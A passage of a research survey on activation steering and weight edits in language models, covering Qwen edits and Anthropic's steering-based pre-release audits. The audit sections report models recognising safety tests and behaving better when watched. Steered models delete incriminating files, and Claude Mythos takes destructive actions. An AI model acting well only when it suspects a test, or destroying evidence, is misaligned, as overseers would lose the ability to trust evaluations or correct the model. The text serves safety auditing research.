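In a preliminary experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, the team steered one attention head while the model answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering and 73.7% with the better of two methods that steer all 128 of the head's coordinates. Steering coordinate 84 alone gave 74.5%, because it raised the score of "yes" on questions where that was correct. Other coordinates promoted irrelevant or wrong tokens and reduced accuracy. The team tried one coordinate in four, so 74.5% is the best of 32 results and probably overstates the benefit of steering a single coordinate. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it.

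AUSteer avoids such a search by comparing pairs of good and bad answers. For each coordinate, it counts the share of pairs in which the value is higher for the good answer, r⁺, and the share in which it is lower, r⁻. It selects the coordinates with the most consistent difference and rescales them:

xᵢ' = xᵢ + αr⁺xᵢ if r⁺ > r⁻, otherwise xᵢ' = xᵢ − αr⁻xᵢ

With α = 0.5 and r⁺ = 0.9, a value of 2 becomes 2.9 and a value of 0 stays at 0, so the method amplifies only the coordinates that the input has already activated.

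Multiplying can move a coordinate in the wrong direction if it is usually negative. Suppose a coordinate is −1 for good answers and −3 for bad ones. Because it is higher for good answers, the rule increases its size, so −1 becomes −1.45, which is closer to the value for bad answers. Adding a constant instead would avoid this problem.

Feng and colleagues report that AUSteer outperformed methods that steer whole components on commonsense reasoning, mathematics and open-ended generation, in tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Higher scores on the target tasks don't show that the model's other abilities are preserved. LinEAS provides better evidence of that, because its sparse edits to Qwen 7B reduced toxicity as much as full edits did and left slightly better MMLU scores.

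### Steering with a single neuron

The columns of an MLP layer's final matrix are the output vectors of its neurons, so steering with one neuron means adding one column to the residual stream. This requires choosing the right neuron but no training, because the vector is already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neuron, and found that the output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

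The natural hope is that a vector the model already uses will do less damage. The *Neuron Persona Library* suggests that this depends heavily on strength. Its makers pushed each of Qwen3 8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model who it was:

h' = h ± c·r·w / |w|

Here w is the neuron's output vector and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, excluding the first token, so c is the relative strength. They began at c = 1.25 and retried at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 whenever a reply was incoherent.

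In 3.9% of the 884,736 final replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The project needed about 1.9 million replies in total and allowed at most three retries per push, so at least 38% of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at the first strength. A single neuron's vector can therefore disrupt the model as much as any other vector. However, these pushes were very strong, and the project used one question and had a language model label the replies.

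If Cammarata is right that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, they could choose neurons by their meaning in the largest models too. They would still need to test how well those neurons steer the model and how much steering them damages its other abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A widely read experiment from November 2026 seemed to offer an alternative to steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. In thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, this small model tends to repeat the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

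Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit is activation steering in another form. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the steps. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It took the difference in means and scaled it to length 1, which gave a direction u for looping. It then edited neurons' output vectors in layers 15 and 19:

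w' = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, the value Astra settled on, a neuron that used to add 2 along u now adds −10. The edit is equivalent to leaving the weights alone and steering with

h' = h + (g·x)u

where x holds the neurons' activations and each entry of g is −α(u·w) for that neuron, or zero if Astra didn't edit it. The direction is fixed, and the strength g·x depends linearly on how active the edited neurons are. If they are silent, nothing happens. This makes the edit a relative of the null-space method, although Astra didn't explicitly require the strength to be zero on productive text.

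When Astra edited every neuron in the two layers, accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 33% at strength α = 1 and to 48% at α = 3. Editing only the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most along u on looping text, with α = 6, gave 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%.

Barry then added the missing requirement by looking for a g that pushed looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount, barely moved productive tokens, and used as few neurons as possible. No g satisfied every constraint, so he penalized violations instead of forbidding them. This is an actual example of the leak that affects null-space projection. With Astra's direction and eight neurons per layer, his edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, his scored 59.7% and Astra's scored 61.9%. Protecting productive tokens thus allowed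 a much smaller edit but hardly changed the results. Wang and colleagues reported further gains from keeping the direction fixed and training the vector that sets the strength, which they call the sensing vector.

For this fault, the strength may not need to vary. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to pick a small number of weights and trained only those. The changes concentrated on one nearly constant coordinate in each of the first three layers. Changing the weights that multiply a constant is the same as adding a constant vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those coordinates.

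Which edit scores higher depends on how many tokens the model may use. With a limit of about 4,000, Syed measured 39.5% for the trained edit and 6.7% for Astra's. With a limit of 32,000, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the trained edit about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with the trained one at half strength gave 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent re-run in which the unedited model already scored 44 to 52% with thinking mode off, the default setting. The edit therefore removed an obstacle and added little or no mathematical ability, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. Loops also held back the model's IFEval score, which rose from 21.0% to 62.3% after the edit. Gains of that size could mask a loss of ability, so a test for damage would compare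 the edited and unedited models with thinking mode off.

Astra did not try its edit on a language model larger than the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) lists Qwen as the largest network in the experiments. The only other language model Astra tried to improve was the smaller Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra had only one attempt for each budget of practice runs. It reached 48.1% with 50 runs of the Qwen model but only 14.1% with 25, so it is unclear how often the procedure would succeed even at this size.

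### Effects and costs

These methods are hard to compare directly because each has a different target and few tests cover more than one kind of ability. Data on damage to other abilities is especially scarce for models above 10 billion parameters. A dash in the table marks a missing value.

| Method | Largest model | Effect | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only at paragraph breaks (VERS) | Qwen3 235B | 35.1% fewer tokens on MATH | 0.8 points on MATH, 5.6 on competition problems |
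| Vector limited to 256 main directions (PRISM) | Llama 3.1 70B | Unsafe tool calls fell from 48.4% to 13.0% | None on harmless tool tasks |
| At most 100 coordinates (Feng and colleagues) | 70B | Better target scores than whole-component steering | — |
| Curved path (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | A straight path strayed 2.8 times as far from normal answers | — |
| One neuron's output vector (*Neuron Persona Library*) | Qwen3 8B | New identity in 3.9% of replies | At least 38% of pushes incoherent at c = 1.25 |
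| Strength set by the activation (Astra's edit) | Qwen3.5 0.8B | MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% | — |
| The same, with productive tokens protected (Barry) | Qwen3.5 0.8B | MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 51.7% | — |

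## What happens when interventions are used on the largest models?

Steering still changes behaviour in large commercial models, and since 2025 it has been part of the safety checks that Anthropic runs before releasing its Claude models. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from one company, which doesn't disclose how many parameters those models have. The effects it reports are often modest, and in one model steering with randomly chosen features produced weaker versions of the same changes.

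### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features from the sparse autoencoders they had trained on its middle layer. In the best-known case, described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model's replies focus on the bridge. But a feature's name can be misleading. Researchers had named this one after the texts that activated it most strongly, and *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge.

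That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects. The team steered 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The team was surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. A possible explanation is that the method adds a fixed amount along each feature's direction, so a given strength probably changed the model's activations by about the same amount for every feature. If damage depends mainly on the size of that change, the ranges should match.

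Even inside the safe range, steering a feature also changed answers on subjects other than its own. Raising the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by 3.9%. One of the more useful features, for considering multiple perspectives, reduced age bias by 17% at a strength of 5 without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

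The tests were all multiple-choice, with ten sampled answers per question, so they could miss small losses and any damage to longer answers. The team also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed its interpretation. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions had side effects similar to those of steering.

### Steering in pre-release audits

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Anthropic calls such recognition "evaluation awareness" and uses steering to find out how much good behaviour depends on it. For example, researchers build a vector from the contrast between a sentence saying that the assistant is being tested and one saying that it is talking to a user, then steer the model away from that vector during a safety test. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, it should misbehave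 more often when steered. Researchers also steer with a control vector to measure how much of any change comes from disturbing the model at all.

| Model | Vectors | Strength | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 SAE features, 4 prompt contrasts | Tuned by hand for each experiment | 10 random SAE features |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SAE features, 4 prompt contrasts | 0.25 of the average activation length, at the middle layer | Random SAE features |
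| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 prompt contrasts | 0.1 of the average middle-layer length, at every layer | Contrasts between unrelated sentences |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the clearest effect. Its main evaluation used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could act unethically, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Every steering vector made it say this less often. Most vectors produced misbehaviour in 0 to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rates were 8 to 9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, while the steered model deleted them.

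The ten random features produced no misbehaviour. If each faced all 100 scenarios, that is none in about 1,000 responses, so strong steering alone is unlikely to explain the highest rates. But the random features had the same length as the other SAE features, while the prompt contrasts kept their own lengths, so the random features are an incomplete control for the contrasts. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some vectors mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, or that steering had weakened the model's reasoning.

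Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less in the main test than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time without steering. The features also only weakly predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 would be misaligned.

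The results for Claude Opus 4.5 were less clear. Steering modestly increased misaligned behaviour in conversations run by an automated auditor, but steering with random SAE features had similar but weaker effects. Anthropic concluded that some of the change probably came from pushing activations outside their usual range. Random SAE features may also have had an effect because they are still meaningful directions. In the smaller models that Ong and colleagues tested, behaviour vectors had many side effects, whereas directions with no meaning had almost none.

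Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness mattered less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. This may be because the company had removed parts of the training that it suspected of teaching models to recognise tests. But the two audits also used somewhat different vectors and tests, so the difference can't be attributed solely to training, let alone to model size.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, only one of the four vectors, the contrast between testing and conversation, clearly increased misaligned behaviour. The model became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from the operator. Control vectors, built from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had much smaller effects. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero, and scores on two tests of practical biology didn't change significantly.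 Anthropic suggests that the tests may understate how open the model is to misuse in real use, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse in any setting.

The results near zero are only weak evidence of good behaviour, because steering didn't remove all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the blackmail scenario, the steered Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of responses. The steered model may have avoided blackmail partly because it still recognised the test.

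The steering strengths used for the two Opus models can't be compared directly either. Vectors added at every layer accumulate, and Anthropic doesn't publish the number of layers in its models, so outsiders can't tell which audit used stronger steering overall.

Anthropic used steering to study why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions, in an experiment from its *System Card* (2026) that *Section 4b* summarises. Adding vectors for positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful, made destructive actions more common. Adding vectors for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as perfectionism and caution made them less common. The summary attributes this to the positive emotions reducing deliberation. The same pattern appeared in unsteered transcripts just before destructive actions, which makes it less likely that steering created the effect.

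Evaluation awareness remained a concern in later models. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words.

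### Natural language autoencoders

Awareness that a model never states is hard to detect from its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for detecting it. Vitenko used this kind of autoencoder to build the VERS vector. Its two language models both start as copies of the model being studied.

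The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt in which one activation h takes the place of a word's vector, and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without seeing h, and produces an estimate ĥ. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of

|h − ĥ|²

The verbaliser's reward is therefore higher when the reconstructor can recover the activation from its description. This objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 to make them readable. After that step alone, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variation in activations, and the full training raised this to between 60 and 80%.

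A researcher steers the model by editing the description, running the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and using the difference between the outputs as the vector, as in VERS. The first test used a rhyming couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered only at the line break. The model stopped using "rabbit" at relative strengths of 0.5 and above, and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat".

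Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might only have promoted that word. A second test avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number with the formula and always an odd one without it. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting vector at the last character of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

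Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the model believed about the reward. But the vector may have only weakened the information about the reward, since the model gives odd numbers anyway when no reward is mentioned. A better test would start with a reward for odd numbers and edit it into a penalty. The answers might then become even if the edit reversed the model's belief, but would stay odd if it only erased the information.

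The researchers also used the descriptions to check the evaluation-awareness vectors. Steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness at a strength of 0.1 made signs of awareness more common in the descriptions on all six tests, and steering away made those signs less common. This held even on knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested. They counted a response as aware if any of 50 sampled descriptions showed signs of awareness, so the rates can be used to compare conditions but don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

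Descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read, though the general theme is usually right. These errors matter less for steering than for reading activations, because an error that appears in both versions of a description should largely cancel in the difference between them. The choice of layer may matter more. Replacing the activation at the line break with the reconstructed "mouse" version had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently worked in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

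The team trained autoencoders for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Throughout training, the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variation in activations than the other two, but it did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were. The training budgets also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method gets better or worse with model size.

### What outsiders can check

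Outside researchers have no access to Claude's activations, so they can't repeat these steering experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce even the unsteered preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public API. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt.

Steering in a commercial product could be equally hard to detect. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with some requests about developing frontier AI models. The system card listed steering vectors as one of the methods and estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion of the document. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had planned to do this without telling users. After heavy criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours,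 and the model now visibly hands such requests to Opus 4.8.

Outsiders can try the methods on open models. Anthropic released natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, according to Hacker News' *Natural Language Autoencoders*. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Vitenko's vector shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 235B, so open-weight experiments also extend beyond 100 billion parameters.

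Small models can also help test whether the audits work. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. The researcher knows how such a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which nobody knows for Claude, and can therefore check whether steering brings out that behaviour.

Without parameter counts, the Claude results can't show whether steering gets harder as models grow, but relative steering strengths can still be roughly compared. Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.5 at its middle layer produced noticeably strange outputs above a relative strength of about 0.25. The Paris vector began to ruin a story in Llama 3.1 8B at a similar strength. The vectors and tests were different, but the comparison gives no sign that the limit is much higher or lower in Opus 4.5.
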